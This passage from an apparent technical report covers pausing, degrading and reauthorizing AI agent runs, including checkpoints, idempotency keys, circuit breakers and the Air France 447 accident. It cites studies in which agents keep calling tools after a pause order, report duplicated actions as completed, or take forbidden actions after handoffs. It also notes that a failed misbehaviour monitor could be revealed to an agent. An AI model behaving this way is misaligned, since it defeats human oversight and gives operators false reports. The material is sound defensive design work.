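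There is still little guidance on what a safe halt means for software. The amended Act calls for European Commission guidelines on the high-risk requirements, including Article 14. The draft guidelines the Commission published in May 2026 deal with the earlier question of which systems count as high-risk.

A draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, comes closer. DIN, the German standards institute, published it in August 2026 as part 3 of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and took public comments until 7 October. Its contents include clauses on "Safe state transition" and "Reaction timeframe", which relate to safe states and process safety time, and a clause on cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible.

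If the EU lists the finished standard in its Official Journal, systems that conform to it will be legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Only one of the Act's planned standards, on quality management, had been published by 21 October 2026, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

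## Paused: halting a run so that it can continue

Someone should be able to resume a paused run later, perhaps on another machine, without losing or repeating anything. That makes a pause harder to build than a kill, which only has to end the process.

### Paused, waiting, idle and cancelled

An agent that shows no activity may be paused, but it may also be in one of three other conditions. The three questions that define a state separate them:

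| Condition | What may the agent still do? | What is preserved? | Whose action ends the state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paused | Nothing new, even if a result arrives | Its place in the task and its authority | That of whoever may resume it |
| Waiting | Continue as soon as a result arrives or a timer runs out | Everything, in the live process | The service's or the timer's |
| Idle | Begin a task when it receives one | No unfinished work | That of whoever sends the next task |
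| Cancelled | Nothing | Perhaps its records, but not its right to continue | Nobody's, because the state is terminal |

Waiting is the easiest state to mistake for being paused. The copying run waits about 30 seconds for the new database to confirm each batch, then sends the next one. If the run is paused when the confirmation arrives, the harness has to store the confirmation and send nothing.

A run whose work has been saved isn't necessarily paused. In Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), cancelling a run keeps the events already stored in its session, according to *Cancel agent runs*. A new run can use those events, but the cancelled run has ended. A feature called "pausing" doesn't necessarily pause runs either. According to Hatchet's *Pausing Workflows*, pausing a workflow only stops new runs from starting, and runs already under way continue.

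### The pause sequence

Suppose the copying run's operator presses "pause" at 2:15:40, ten seconds after the agent sent batch 32. A sound pause has six steps:

1. The harness records who asked for the pause and why, and changes the run's state to "pausing", the equivalent of PackML's "holding".
2. It refuses new tool calls, including any that the model has requested but the harness hasn't yet sent.
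3. It lets the calls already under way finish, up to a time limit. Here that means the insertion of batch 32.
4. The run reaches a safe point, where it can halt without leaving an action half done. This happens at 2:16:00, when the database confirms the batch.
5. The harness writes the checkpoint.
6. Once the checkpoint is safely stored, it reports "paused".

The harness itself has to refuse tool calls, and it has to do so early. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a system that generates safety tests for agents, includes a test in which an agent receives an order to interrupt its work. The agent fails if it runs a queued operation before pausing, or if it acknowledges the pause but keeps calling tools. Neither can happen if the harness has already stopped passing calls on.

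Calls already under way are harder to handle because the harness may not be able to take them back. Eino, an open-source framework from CloudWeGo, can stop an agent after the model finishes its reply or after all current tool calls finish. CloudWeGo's *Agent Cancel and TurnLoop Quick Start* recommends always setting a time limit because the agent may never reach the chosen stopping point. When the limit expires, Eino cancels the run immediately.

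The checkpoint should fail closed. *ModelLess* (2026), a system for running language models on shared graphics processors, applies this rule to model servers. To pause a server, it stops admitting requests, lets each current request finish its step, and saves its progress. A server never resumes from a half-written checkpoint. The equivalent for an agent is to stay in "pausing", and keep refusing new calls, until the harness has stored the whole checkpoint.

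Some products omit the last step. Temporal is a durable-execution engine, which runs long programs so that they can survive crashes. Temporal's *Workflow Pause* lists a limitation of the feature: nothing indicates when all in-flight work has finished. An operator who sees "paused" at 2:15:45 therefore can't tell whether batch 32 is still arriving. A harness built on such an engine would have to keep its own count of unfinished calls.

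### What the checkpoint must contain

A saved conversation is not enough to resume from. For the copying run, the checkpoint needs:

- the position in the task (batches 1 to 32 copied, batch 33 next)
- the conversation as the model last received it, with standing instructions stored separately so that compaction can't remove them
- every tool call, marked as completed, not sent or unknown, with the result if there is one
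- the resources the run holds, such as the write lock, and when they expire
- the sub-agents and the state of each
- which credential the run was using and when it expires, but not the secret itself
- the versions of the model, the tool definitions and the harness
- who paused the run and why

"Unknown" needs its own label because a call that got no answer may still have worked. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes a design for software that runs agents, never treats a timeout, a missing response or a dead process as evidence that a call didn't happen. The outcome stays unknown until evidence such as a receipt from the service settles it. *Agent libOS* also warns that restoring a checkpoint doesn't undo outside effects. If the harness restores a checkpoint taken after batch 31, batch 32's records are still in the new database.

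The harness should also check that it can read the checkpoint back. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) tested how five agent frameworks save and resume their work. LangGraph 1.2.9, one of the most widely used, stored data that broke the developer's own format rules without giving an error. If that happens during a pause, the operator may not discover the problem until they press "resume", after the original process has gone.

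### Cooperative pausing and forced termination

Pauses in *enclawed* are *cooperative*, because the agent's own code has to check whether to halt. It does so by calling a function named `checkpoint()` between actions. (Despite the name, the function is a place to halt and not a stored copy.)

The paper gives a practical reason for preferring this to forced termination. Agent software often runs several tasks in turn within a single thread, and killing one partway through a change can leave their shared data half altered. In the copying run, the harness might have marked batch 32 as finished but not yet updated the number of records copied.

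The paper also cites complete mediation, the security principle that a system should check every access for permission (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975). This supports explicit checks, but not checks that a developer has to remember to add. If a developer leaves out a call to `checkpoint()`, no pause can take effect until the next call. Putting the check inside the harness function that carries out tool calls avoids this, since no tool call can bypass it.

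Cooperative pausing fails when a call hangs, because the run never reaches its next check and the harness has to kill the process. If that happens during batch 32, the latest checkpoint is the one saved after batch 31, and the outcome of batch 32 is unknown.

*enclawed* has a partial remedy, a buffer that stores each reversible action together with the action that would undo it. For an inserted batch of records, the undo action would be to delete them. By default the buffer can use up to half of the machine's memory, and when it is full, it drops the oldest actions, which then become permanent. The buffer is held in memory, so killing the process that contains it erases it, and none of the stored actions can then be undone.

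### How frameworks resume a run

Frameworks differ mainly in how much code they run again on resuming.

A LangGraph developer builds an agent out of *nodes*, each a piece of code. Calling the function `interrupt()` inside a node halts the run. A checkpointer saves the run's state under a thread ID, and the run waits indefinitely. Developers often use this to ask for approval, but any pause works the same way. According to LangChain's *Interrupts*, the framework's official documentation, a resumed node restarts from its first line, so any code before the interrupt runs again.

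Suppose a node inserts batch 32 and then interrupts the run so the operator can confirm the count. When the operator confirms it, the code before the interrupt runs again and inserts batch 32 a second time. LangChain recommends placing such actions after the interrupt, moving them to a separate node, or making them safe to repeat. In *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a developer on LangChain's forum calls splitting nodes in two for this reason "ceremony forced by the runtime".

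Repeating completed work after a pause is a design choice, and other frameworks have avoided it. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) found that Microsoft's Agent Framework and OpenAI's Agents SDK did not repeat completed work, because they save the results with the data used to resume.

Genkit, Google's framework for AI applications, makes the developer choose between two ways to resume an interrupted tool call. *Agent interrupts* explains that "respond" supplies the tool's result directly, so the tool doesn't run again. "Restart" runs the tool again with its original input, for example after someone has refreshed its credentials. Genkit checks both kinds of reply against the session's history and rejects a restart whose input has changed.

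Temporal relies on *replay*. It separates the workflow, the code that decides the order of steps, from activities, the steps that affect the outside world, and it logs every event. Mistral AI's *Events* describes replay for a workflow product that works the same way. The workflow code runs again from the top, but when it reaches a completed activity, the engine reads the stored result from the log. The copying run would pass through batches 1 to 31 almost instantly, receiving "500 copied" each time, and send nothing until batch 32.

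Replay depends on the code making the same decisions each time, and a language model may make different ones. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, points out that an agent restored from a checkpoint writes slightly different requests than it did before, which outside services treat as new ones. The harness therefore has to log the model's replies as well as the tools' results, and read both back during a replay.

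Even a perfect log leaves a gap between an action and its record. Temporal's *Activity Definition* describes a worker (the process that carries out activities) that finishes an activity and crashes just before reporting it. The log has no record that the activity finished, so Temporal runs it again. AWS's durable-execution software lets developers choose how to handle this. By default, a step runs at least once and may repeat. For actions such as charging a card, AWS recommends "at most once", though the step may then never happen.

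Agent frameworks don't always behave as documented. Khan found that CrewAI 1.15.2 repeated completed steps after a restore, contrary to its documentation. LangGraph kept completed work across interrupts but repeated some of it after the operating system killed the process.

Khan also had several processes resume the same interrupted LangGraph run at once. In most tests, all of them carried out the action the interrupt was guarding. Two operators who press "resume" at the same time could therefore send a payment twice. Helix, another agent framework, prevents this by atomically changing the run's status from interrupted to active, so only one caller can succeed and the others get an error.

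### Idempotency keys and batch 32

An operation is *idempotent* if doing it twice has the same result as doing it once. Setting a customer's address is idempotent, but adding a row to a table isn't. An *idempotency key* is a unique label that makes a request safe to repeat. The service records each key it has handled, and if the same key arrives again, it returns the earlier result without acting. As Temporal stresses, the service has to enforce this, so a key gives no protection if the service ignores it.

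Suppose the database stops responding during batch 32, and the harness times out and pauses the run with the batch marked unknown. The table shows how many rows from the batch are in the new database after the run resumes. The correct number is 500. These counts apply if the agent sends records one at a time and the database accepts duplicates.

| What happened to batch 32 | Resend everything, no key | Check, then send what is missing, no key | Resend everything, one key per record |
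|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing arrived | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 214 records arrived | 714 | 500 | 500 |
| All arrived, but the reply got lost | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| All were delayed and arrive after the check | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 |

Checking first works in every case but the last. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that no amount of checking can solve the last case. Until a delayed request arrives, it looks exactly like a lost one, so any method that eventually resends lost requests will also resend a request that is delayed long enough. Waiting before the check helps only if the delay has a known limit, and few services publish one.

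Li also tested nine recent models on simulated services such as billing, email and databases. The frontier models duplicated an action in 0.5% of episodes when a check could reveal what had happened, but in 56% when the request was still on its way. Letting every write accept a key cut the overall rate of duplicates from 28% to 4%. In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, so an operator can't rely on its final message to find duplicates.

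A batch of inserts should either be a single transaction or have a key for each record. If one key covers 500 separate inserts and the run stops after 214, a service that marks the key as used on receipt will ignore the second attempt and leave 286 records missing. A service that marks it only at the end will insert the first 214 records twice. Many databases don't accept such keys, but a rule that no two rows may have the same customer number also prevents the duplicates here.

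The harness should create the keys, not the model. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) studied agents, mostly running older models, whose code had failed after some of its changes had taken effect. It estimates that about a quarter of the agents' recovery attempts did harm, and that two thirds of the harmful ones duplicated something. In a small trial, having a model label its own operations made no detectable difference, because the model gave an operation a new label when retrying it.

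They also considered deriving the key from the request's content. That would have caught 85% of the duplicated writes, but also matched repeats that the task required, such as putting a product back in a cart after emptying it. The copying run is easier to fix because the harness can combine the run's number with the customer's number and save the key before sending the record. No key would help with the remaining third of the harm, which included deleted user data and orders for the wrong product.

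### Resuming after a long pause

Suppose instead that batch 32 went through normally, but the operator goes home and resumes the run at 9:00 a.m. Everything outside the run has continued in the meantime. Temporal's time limits, for example, keep running during a pause, so a workflow can time out while paused. Keeping a run ready to resume can also require reserving hardware. By default, *ModelLess* reserves a paused server's processors for 15 minutes, then puts the server's unfinished requests back in the queue and discards the checkpoint.

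Before the copying run writes anything, the harness should compare the checkpoint with the present:

- **Data.** The harness released the write lock at 2:35, so the run has to find any copied records that customers have edited since and copy them again. Kitaru, a tool from ZenML that saves and replays agents' work, applies a similar rule. It refuses to apply a saved tool result if the current state differs from the state in which the tool originally ran.
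- **Credentials.** The run's credential expired at 3:00. Pressing "resume" should therefore move the run to awaiting reauthorization and not to running.
- **Model.** The provider may have replaced the model. A new version can read the old conversation but may interpret a half-finished plan differently, so the harness should ask for the recorded version or tell the operator that it has gone.
- **Tools and code.** A tool that used to add rows may now overwrite them. CloudWeGo's *Interrupt & CheckPoint User Manual* requires the agent's structure and settings to be exactly the same on resuming. LangGraph matches answers to interrupts by their order within a node, so if a developer swaps two questions during the pause, the answer to one may go to the other.

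Any approval that the run received before the pause needs a separate check.

The harness can adjust these checks to what happened during the pause. If it held the write lock throughout, no customer can have changed a record, so it can skip comparing all 16,000 copies. If any check fails, the run should stay halted while someone deals with the difference.

### Passing a pause down to sub-agents

Pausing a parent run often leaves its sub-agents working. Temporal's *Workflow Pause* applies to one workflow at a time and doesn't pause its child workflows. Eino's cancellation affects only the top-level agent unless the developer adds the `WithRecursive()` option.

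In the copying run, the email sub-agent may then act on information that the operator paused the run to check, and the operator probably believes that the emails have stopped too. If the sub-agent finishes while its parent is paused, the harness has to store the result for later.

A pause can also fail to stop actions that the parent itself started in parallel. Khan tested five frameworks that can pause for approval before an action, and in all five the pause halted only its own branch of the work. In 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, all 577 actions scheduled for the same step as the pause ran before anyone had answered, so a refusal would have come too late to stop them. None of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps ran before an answer.

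How often this matters depends on how often the model requests several actions at once. On ten tasks Khan wrote for the purpose, GPT-4o combined the action needing approval with another call in 14% of runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 4%. In more natural customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time.

To pause an agent and all its sub-agents, the harness should first block the parent's new calls so that it can't start any more sub-agents. Each sub-agent then goes through the same six steps, and the parent's state changes to "paused" only after every sub-agent has confirmed that it has paused. If one doesn't confirm in time, the harness can revoke its credentials and tell the operator which one it was. A sub-agent that only reads a log could reasonably continue, as long as the parent's status lists it as an exception.

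Resuming a run can repeat steps it had already completed. When a LangGraph node calls another graph and that graph is interrupted, resuming restarts both the calling node and the interrupted node from the beginning. If the calling node had already launched the email sub-agent, it may launch a second one unless that launch also has an idempotency key.

Eino gives every interrupt an address that identifies the agent, the node and the tool call. According to CloudWeGo's *Eino Human-in-the-Loop Framework*, any interrupted component that a resume request doesn't name must interrupt itself again. The operator can then restart the copying while the email sub-agent stays paused, but only if the developer has written that second interrupt into the sub-agent's code.

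## Degraded: continuing with less capability or less permission

If the copying continues while the email sub-agent stays paused, the run as a whole is degraded, meaning it continues with less capability or less permission than normal. The harness imposes a loss of permission but can only detect a loss of capability.

### Capability and permission

*Degraded capability* means something the agent relies on is missing or worse than usual. A tool may be down, or a weaker model may have replaced the normal one. *Degraded permission* means the harness allows the agent less than usual. For example, the agent might be allowed to read but not write, to refund up to $50 instead of $500, or to act only with a person's approval for every action.

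*Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a specification for how agents report their condition, uses "degraded" only for reduced capability. Its examples are slow responses and fallback to a smaller model. It has separate labels for a tool that doesn't respond ("dependency-down") and for expired or invalid credentials ("auth-error"). None of its nine health states describes a fully functional agent that its operator has restricted.

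Let *N* be the set of actions the agent may take on its own in normal operation, and *D* the set it may take on its own in the degraded state. Permission is degraded if *D* is a proper subset of *N* (*D* ⊊ *N*), meaning that every action in *D* is also in *N*, but at least one action in *N* is missing from *D*. Actions of different sizes count as different actions, so lowering a refund limit to $50 removes a $400 refund from the set but leaves a $40 one. Requiring approval for an action also removes it from the set, because the agent can no longer take it on its own.

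Some fallbacks give an agent more permission instead of less. Suppose an agent normally looks up orders through a read-only interface, and the harness gives it direct access to the order database when that interface goes down. The agent can now change orders, which it couldn't do before, though its developers would probably still call it degraded because it works more slowly.

If two faults each restrict the agent, it may take only the actions that both restrictions allow, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂. An email outage stops the copying run from sending messages, and a wrong record count stops it from writing to the new database. With both faults, it can only read. When the email service recovers, the harness should let the run send messages again but not write to the database. If the actions that remain can't advance the task at all, the harness should halt the run.

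### When a loss of capability should reduce permission

*Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) defines a degraded state as one in which a run can't proceed under its usual assumptions without checking them again. The agent's permissions depend on those assumptions, because the operator set them assuming the agent had a certain model, certain tools and certain checks on its work.

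Suppose a customer-service agent may issue refunds of up to $500 and gets one in 1,000 wrong. Its usual model goes down for two hours, and the harness switches to a smaller one that gets one in 50 wrong. If the agent issues 400 refunds in that time, about eight will be wrong instead of fewer than one, at a cost of up to $4,000. Lowering the refund limit to $50 during the outage reduces that maximum to $400.

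AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms*, part of the company's guidance on building agents, recommends this kind of model fallback. It also recommends notifying users when quality drops, but does not recommend reducing the fallback model's permissions. A notice helps a user who is reading an answer, but does little about a refund the agent has already issued.

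Reducing permission can overload the person who approves refunds. If half of the 400 refunds are above $50 and each needs approval, that person has to decide one every 36 seconds for two hours and is unlikely to look closely at any of them. Holding the larger refunds until the usual model returns may be better. If the company has tested the smaller model on refunds and found it just as accurate, it has no reason to lower the limit.

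The right response also depends on whether the lost tool does part of the work or checks it. The copying run can continue without email because no copied record depends on it. If the harness can no longer count the records in the new database, the agent can still copy, but nobody would notice missing records. The harness should then stop the writes, even though the write tool still works.

### The circuit breaker

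A *circuit breaker* is software that sits between an agent and a service and stops passing on requests when too many have failed. Its three states take their names from electrical circuits, in which current flows when the circuit is closed:

- **Closed:** requests go through, and the breaker counts the failures.
- **Open:** the breaker refuses every request immediately, without contacting the service.
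- **Half-open:** the breaker lets a trial request through. If it succeeds, the breaker closes, and if it fails, the breaker opens again.

AWS recommends a circuit breaker for every outside service and gives example settings: 50% errors in 60 seconds, five consecutive timeouts, and a recovery attempt every 30 seconds. It names the states healthy, degraded and open. It doesn't list a half-open state, but the recovery attempt serves the same purpose.

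Suppose about six records fail in each batch of the copying run, so the sub-agent sends an email every five seconds. Each request times out after five seconds without an answer.

| Time | Event | Breaker |
|---|---|---|
| 2:05:00 | The email service stops responding | Closed |
| 2:05:25 | The fifth request in a row times out | Opens |
| 2:05:55 | A trial email fails | Half-open, then open again |
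| 2:06:25 to 2:16:55 | Another 22 trials fail, one every 30 seconds | The same each time |
| 2:17:10 | The service recovers | Still open |
| 2:17:25 | A trial email succeeds | Half-open, then closed |

The timeout threshold opens the breaker here. At 2:05:25, only 5 of the last minute's 12 requests have failed, which is below 50%. The error rate matters more when a service fails intermittently. For example, a service that rejects every other request never produces five timeouts in a row, but its error rate reaches 50%.

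AWS warns that agents without a cutoff keep calling a failing service and add to its load. It also recommends storing the circuit breaker's state where every agent can read it, so that other agents using the same email service don't each wait through five timeouts.

A trial request is a real action. If the service sends emails, for example, the harness should send its trials to one of the company's own addresses, not to a customer.

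### The record-copying run without email

When the breaker opens at 2:05:25, the harness puts the run in a degraded state. The agent may still read from the old database and write to the new one, but neither it nor its sub-agent may send email.

When the service a sub-agent uses to contact customers is down, the harness should block every route to those customers, including the broken one. Otherwise, the sub-agent may use another tool it has, such as one for sending text messages.

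By the time the breaker closes, 149 emails are due. Sending them at once could overload a service that has just recovered, so the harness should spread them out. Some may no longer be needed, because a record that failed at 2:06 may have copied successfully on a retry at 2:10. Keeping a list of customers is therefore better than queuing finished emails, because the harness can check which records are still missing before writing to anyone. The five requests that timed out may or may not have succeeded, so each needs an idempotency key.

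The copying finishes at about 2:40. If email is still down then, the run can only wait. It isn't complete, because some customers haven't been told about their missing records, but it no longer needs the write lock. The harness should release the lock and suspend the run, in PackML's sense, until the email service returns.

### Airbus's control laws

Airbus names the degraded states of its airliners' flight controls. On a fly-by-wire aircraft such as the A330, the pilot moves a sidestick, and computers use a set of rules called a *control law* to calculate how to move the control surfaces on the wings and tail.

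Under normal law, the computers keep the aircraft within preset limits (Airbus, 2023). One limit is on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Beyond a critical angle, the wing stalls, losing much of its lift. According to SKYbrary's *Flight Control Laws*, failures progressively remove these protections, until multiple failures leave the aircraft in an unprotected direct mode.

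BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's air accident investigators, describes the A330's laws:

| Law | What the sidestick controls | What guards against a stall |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | The aircraft's vertical acceleration and its rate of roll | The computers, even if the pilot holds the stick fully back |
| Alternate | Vertical acceleration as before, and either the rate of roll or the roll surfaces directly | A warning |
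| Direct | The control surfaces directly | A warning |

The computers compare three airspeed measurements and normally use the middle one. If one differs too much from the others, they reject it and average the remaining two. If those two also disagree too much, the computers reject both and change to alternate law. A sudden drop of more than 30 knots in one second has the same effect.

An Airbus pilot can't stall the aircraft in normal law but can in alternate law, so a loss of capability adds to the set of things the pilot can do. Degraded permission does the opposite and shrinks that set. Airbus has good reason to give the pilot more freedom here, because the computers can't enforce limits using unreliable speed data and someone has to keep flying the aircraft.

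If an agent's harness can't check whether an action is within a limit, it can usually fail closed by refusing the action. Dropping the limit because the data for it is missing gives the agent more freedom just when the harness has less information.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the BEA, ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected and the controls changed to alternate law. The pilot flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. It hit the sea at 2:14:28.

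The original fault made each of the cockpit's speed displays wrong for about a minute at most, but the aircraft stayed in alternate law for the rest of the flight. BEA's simulation of the first 54 seconds suggests that without the pilot's inputs, the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left, with only small changes in pitch and altitude.

The crew had notice of the change because the other pilot read out the message about alternate law. BEA thinks the pilot flying may not have fully understood what it meant, and may have shared a common belief that the aircraft couldn't stall. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it.

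BEA looked at 17 similar events and found that many of those crews had considered the stall warning inconsistent with their situation. The missing protection was one of several factors in the Air France 447 crash. Neither copilot had trained in flying manually at high altitude, and BEA also cites confusing messages and a breakdown in teamwork.

In a safety article, Airbus relies on the crew's awareness of the situation as a safeguard when automatic systems stop working. Air France 447 shows how weak that safeguard can be when the crew has little practice flying without an automatic protection. An operator could make a similar mistake if a harness that normally blocks duplicate payments stops checking for them during an outage. Even after reading a message that the check has stopped, the operator may approve payments as if it were still working.

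### An agent that is degraded without knowing it

An agent learns about a fault only from what its tools return. *The Agent Degraded-Mode Spec Is the Document You Didn't Write*, a practitioner's blog post on tianpan.co, describes how a tool's wrapper, the code around it, can hide a failure. Some wrappers catch an error and return an empty result, which the model takes for a real answer. Others return yesterday's stored data without marking it as old. In the post's example, an assistant tells a customer that their balance is $0 because the lookup service is down.

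In the copying run, the wrapper might return an empty list when the old database times out. The agent then concludes that batch 33 is empty, skips its 500 customers and moves on to batch 34. No tool has reported an error, so a circuit breaker that counts errors stays closed.

The wrapper therefore has to distinguish "no records" from "no answer". tianpan.co recommends that the wrapper also set a "degraded" flag itself, because models often leave such problems out of their replies. For each tool, developers should decide in advance how the agent will respond to each kind of failure. Two-hour-old data may be good enough for summarizing a manual but useless for finding out what changed in the last hour.

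Telling the agent about a restriction is worthwhile even when the harness enforces it. An agent that doesn't know why its emails keep failing may waste time retrying them or look for a way around the problem.

### An agent that has been told

Telling an agent about a restriction doesn't ensure that it will comply. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) studied what happens to constraints when one agent hands a task to another. In normal handoffs, the constraint lost its force every time, and the receiving agent took a forbidden action in 54% of episodes. When the receiving agent got the task's state directly, it took no forbidden actions in 48 episodes.

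In the same study, agents almost always recognized that something was blocking them when all the missing information was restored, but far fewer did so without the label telling them to stop. The experiments concerned handoffs, not outages, but they suggest that "email is currently unavailable" is a poor notice. "Do not contact customers by any route until the harness lifts this restriction" is better, and the harness should repeat it directly to every sub-agent.

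A notice to the agent needs to describe the restriction but not necessarily the fault that caused it. If a misbehaviour monitor has failed, for example, disclosing the fault would let a badly behaved agent know that it is not being monitored.

### An agent that keeps switching

Flight directors are bars on pilots' displays that show how to steer. They disappear when too few measurements are valid, and return by themselves once the data has been valid for about one second. On Air France 447, they disappeared and returned four times between 2:10:08 and 2:10:47, according to the BEA.

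The flight directors also came back with different instructions. Before the fault they were guiding the pilots to hold their cruising altitude, but when they returned at 2:10:26 their target was a climb of 6,000 feet per minute. BEA thinks their return made them more credible to the pilots. The autopilot comes back only if a pilot presses a button, and BEA recommended a review of whether the flight directors should also require a button press.

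An agent that keeps switching between normal and degraded operation has similar problems. Its permissions change partway through a task, and each return to normal may restart work that the next fault interrupts.

The usual remedy is *hysteresis*, which means using separate thresholds for entering and leaving a state. A thermostat might turn the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21. With a single threshold of 20, tiny changes in temperature would keep switching the heating on and off.

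*Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) reports monitoring scores that show the problem. One agent's score dropped to 64.9 at 8:31, then stayed between 63 and 67 until monitoring stopped three hours later. The agent recovered only after people intervened. With a single threshold of 65, it could have switched between normal and degraded all morning. If it had become degraded below 65 and returned to normal only above 75, it would have stayed degraded throughout.

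Those thresholds would still have let an agent that had really recovered return to normal. Another agent's score fell to 62.4 at 8:31 and reached a low of 53.8, but was back at its usual 79 by 10:10 without help. That agent would have become degraded at 8:31 and returned to normal shortly after 10:00.

Circuit breakers can switch repeatedly too. Suppose the email service can answer one trial request but fails under normal traffic. The breaker closes after the trial, reopens 25 seconds later after five timeouts, and tries again 30 seconds after that, so it opens about 65 times an hour. Requiring five successful trials in a row before closing would make this less likely, but it would also keep email unavailable for two more minutes after a real recovery.

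A minimum waiting time works similarly. In December 2010 EASA, Europe's aviation safety regulator, told crews who had lost reliable airspeed readings not to reconnect the autopilot until the readings had been consistent for 30 seconds.

It makes sense to restrict an agent's permissions quickly and restore them slowly. An unnecessary restriction usually delays the work somewhat, but lifting one too early gives full permissions to an agent that is still faulty. Developers have to implement this themselves, because standards may not require it. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)*, for instance, allows any health state to change to any other.

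Hysteresis doesn't help if the entry threshold is badly chosen. AWS's *Graceful degradation and configuration management* warns that fixed thresholds may trigger during ordinary changes in traffic or miss a gradual decline. It recommends learning what is normal for each agent and combining signals from several stages of its work.

### AgentCity's DEGRADED state

Some designs also require a person's consent before normal running resumes. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a system for governing agents that belong to different owners. The system enters a DEGRADED state when an outage has lasted for a set time (30 minutes by default). It releases no outputs in this state and leaves it only when the outage is over and a person has authorized it to resume. If no authorized person responds, the system aborts the work.

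Despite its name, this state is closer to awaiting reauthorization than to degraded, because nothing leaves the system until a person agrees.

The 30-minute threshold is a design choice that Ruan and Zhang haven't tested. They describe their experiments as still in progress and all their claims as hypotheses. They plan to simulate an influx of hostile agents, the loss of reliable ones and a failed quality audit, but not an outage. They also leave attacks on the underlying infrastructure out of scope.

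It would work poorly for the copying run because, if the new database failed at 2:16, the state would not begin until 2:46, after the 2:35 deadline for releasing the write lock. The time limit should depend on the process safety time, which varies by task.

Requiring a person is easier to justify, but not for every outage. After the 12-minute email failure, someone would have to get up at 2:17 a.m. to confirm what a trial email had already shown. *HearthNet* (2026), a system of agents for smart homes, has a less demanding rule. If an agent returns after a crash and issues a command based on an outdated record of the home or an expired permission, the coordinating agent refuses the command. The agent must then update its information and request a new authorization, which another agent can grant.

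## Awaiting reauthorization: waiting for credentials, approval or renewed authority

Unlike a paused run, a run awaiting reauthorization needs more than someone pressing "resume". A label such as "waiting for user" doesn't show what kind of reply the run needs.

### Four kinds of waiting

A run that needs something from a person may be waiting for information, for a credential, for approval of one action, or for renewed authority over the whole run. Each of these could happen to the copying run:

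| Waiting for | What starts the wait | What ends it | A reply that must not end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Two records have the same customer number, and the agent doesn't know which is current | An answer that identifies the record | "Go ahead" |
| A credential | The database login has expired | A valid login from whoever issues them | "Yes, carry on" |
| Approval of one action | The agent wants to delete 12 duplicate records, and a rule reserves deletions for a person | A decision about that deletion | "Which 12?", or a new login that happens to allow deletions |
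| Renewed authority over the run | The company authorized the run for one night, and the night is over | A new grant that covers the run | Approval of one deletion, or a new login |

Waiting for information is not awaiting reauthorization, because the agent already has permission to act and only needs to know how.

Suppose a harness has a single "waiting" flag that any message from the operator clears. The agent asks to delete 12 duplicate records, and the operator replies, "Which 12?" That reply clears the flag, the model runs again, and nothing prevents it from deleting the records. The harness should end this wait only when it has recorded a decision about the deletion.

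Credentials and authority are also easy to confuse. A credential is what a service accepts as proof of permission, and authority is the permission itself. A company might authorize the run until 5:00 a.m. but give it logins that last an hour, so that a stolen login soon becomes useless. The harness can then renew the login at 3:00 without asking anyone, but it should refuse after 5:00, because otherwise the one-night limit would have no effect.

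Authority over a run can be used up as well as expire. IETF's draft *OAuth2.0 Ext. for Multi-Agent Collab* (2026) would extend OAuth, a standard for giving software limited access to a service, to put a group of agents under one grant. The grant limits what they may use, what they may do with it and how many times. No sub-agent's permissions can be broader than the group's. If the copying run had a grant for 85 batch writes and had to retry six batches, it would run out of authority just before the last write.

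*OAuth 2.0 Scope Aggregation for Multi-Step AI Agent Workflows* (Jia and Peng, 2026) proposes that an agent ask once for all the permissions a workflow needs. The user avoids repeated consent requests but has to authorize later steps before seeing the results of earlier ones.

Withdrawing authority over a whole run may not stop it. In an early draft of AAuth, another authorization protocol, someone approves an agent's "mission" as a whole. According to *AAuth now has a mission layer*, revoking the mission doesn't guarantee that the agent stops, partly because its existing tokens may still be valid. A 60-minute token could remain valid for most of an hour after the mission is revoked.

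### Task states in A2A

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol through which agents built by different companies can give each other work. Version 1.0 came out in March 2026. A client, which may itself be an agent, sends a message to a second agent, which can create a *task* to keep track of the work. Apart from a value for "unknown", a task has eight possible states:

- **In progress:** submitted, working
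- **Interrupted:** INPUT_REQUIRED, AUTH_REQUIRED
- **Terminal:** completed, failed, canceled, rejected (the agent has decided not to do the task)

INPUT_REQUIRED means the agent needs more information. In an example from A2A's specification, a client asks an agent to book a flight but doesn't give the route. The client then sends "From San Francisco to New York" in a message with the task's ID, and the agent can continue.

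The specification's list of states describes AUTH_REQUIRED as a need for authentication, which normally means proof of identity. Its detailed rules also cover permission, giving as examples an access token for another service and a person's approval before a destructive action. AUTH_REQUIRED can therefore mean waiting for a credential, approval or renewed authority. Unless the two sides have agreed on something more precise, only the agent's written explanation shows which.

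An ordinary message shouldn't end the AUTH_REQUIRED state. A2A recommends that agents accept messages while they wait, so the client can negotiate, correct or reject the request. But by default, the credential has to arrive *out of band*, meaning separately from the task's messages. (A2A also counts a person's approval as a credential.) Once it arrives, the agent may continue immediately, without another message from the client.

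### How a request reaches someone who can decide

The client that receives an authorization request may be unable to grant it. Section 7.6.2 of the specification lets the client ask a person, another agent or a service. If the client is an agent working on a task for another client, it can also change that task to AUTH_REQUIRED. That client can do the same, which creates a chain of waiting tasks.

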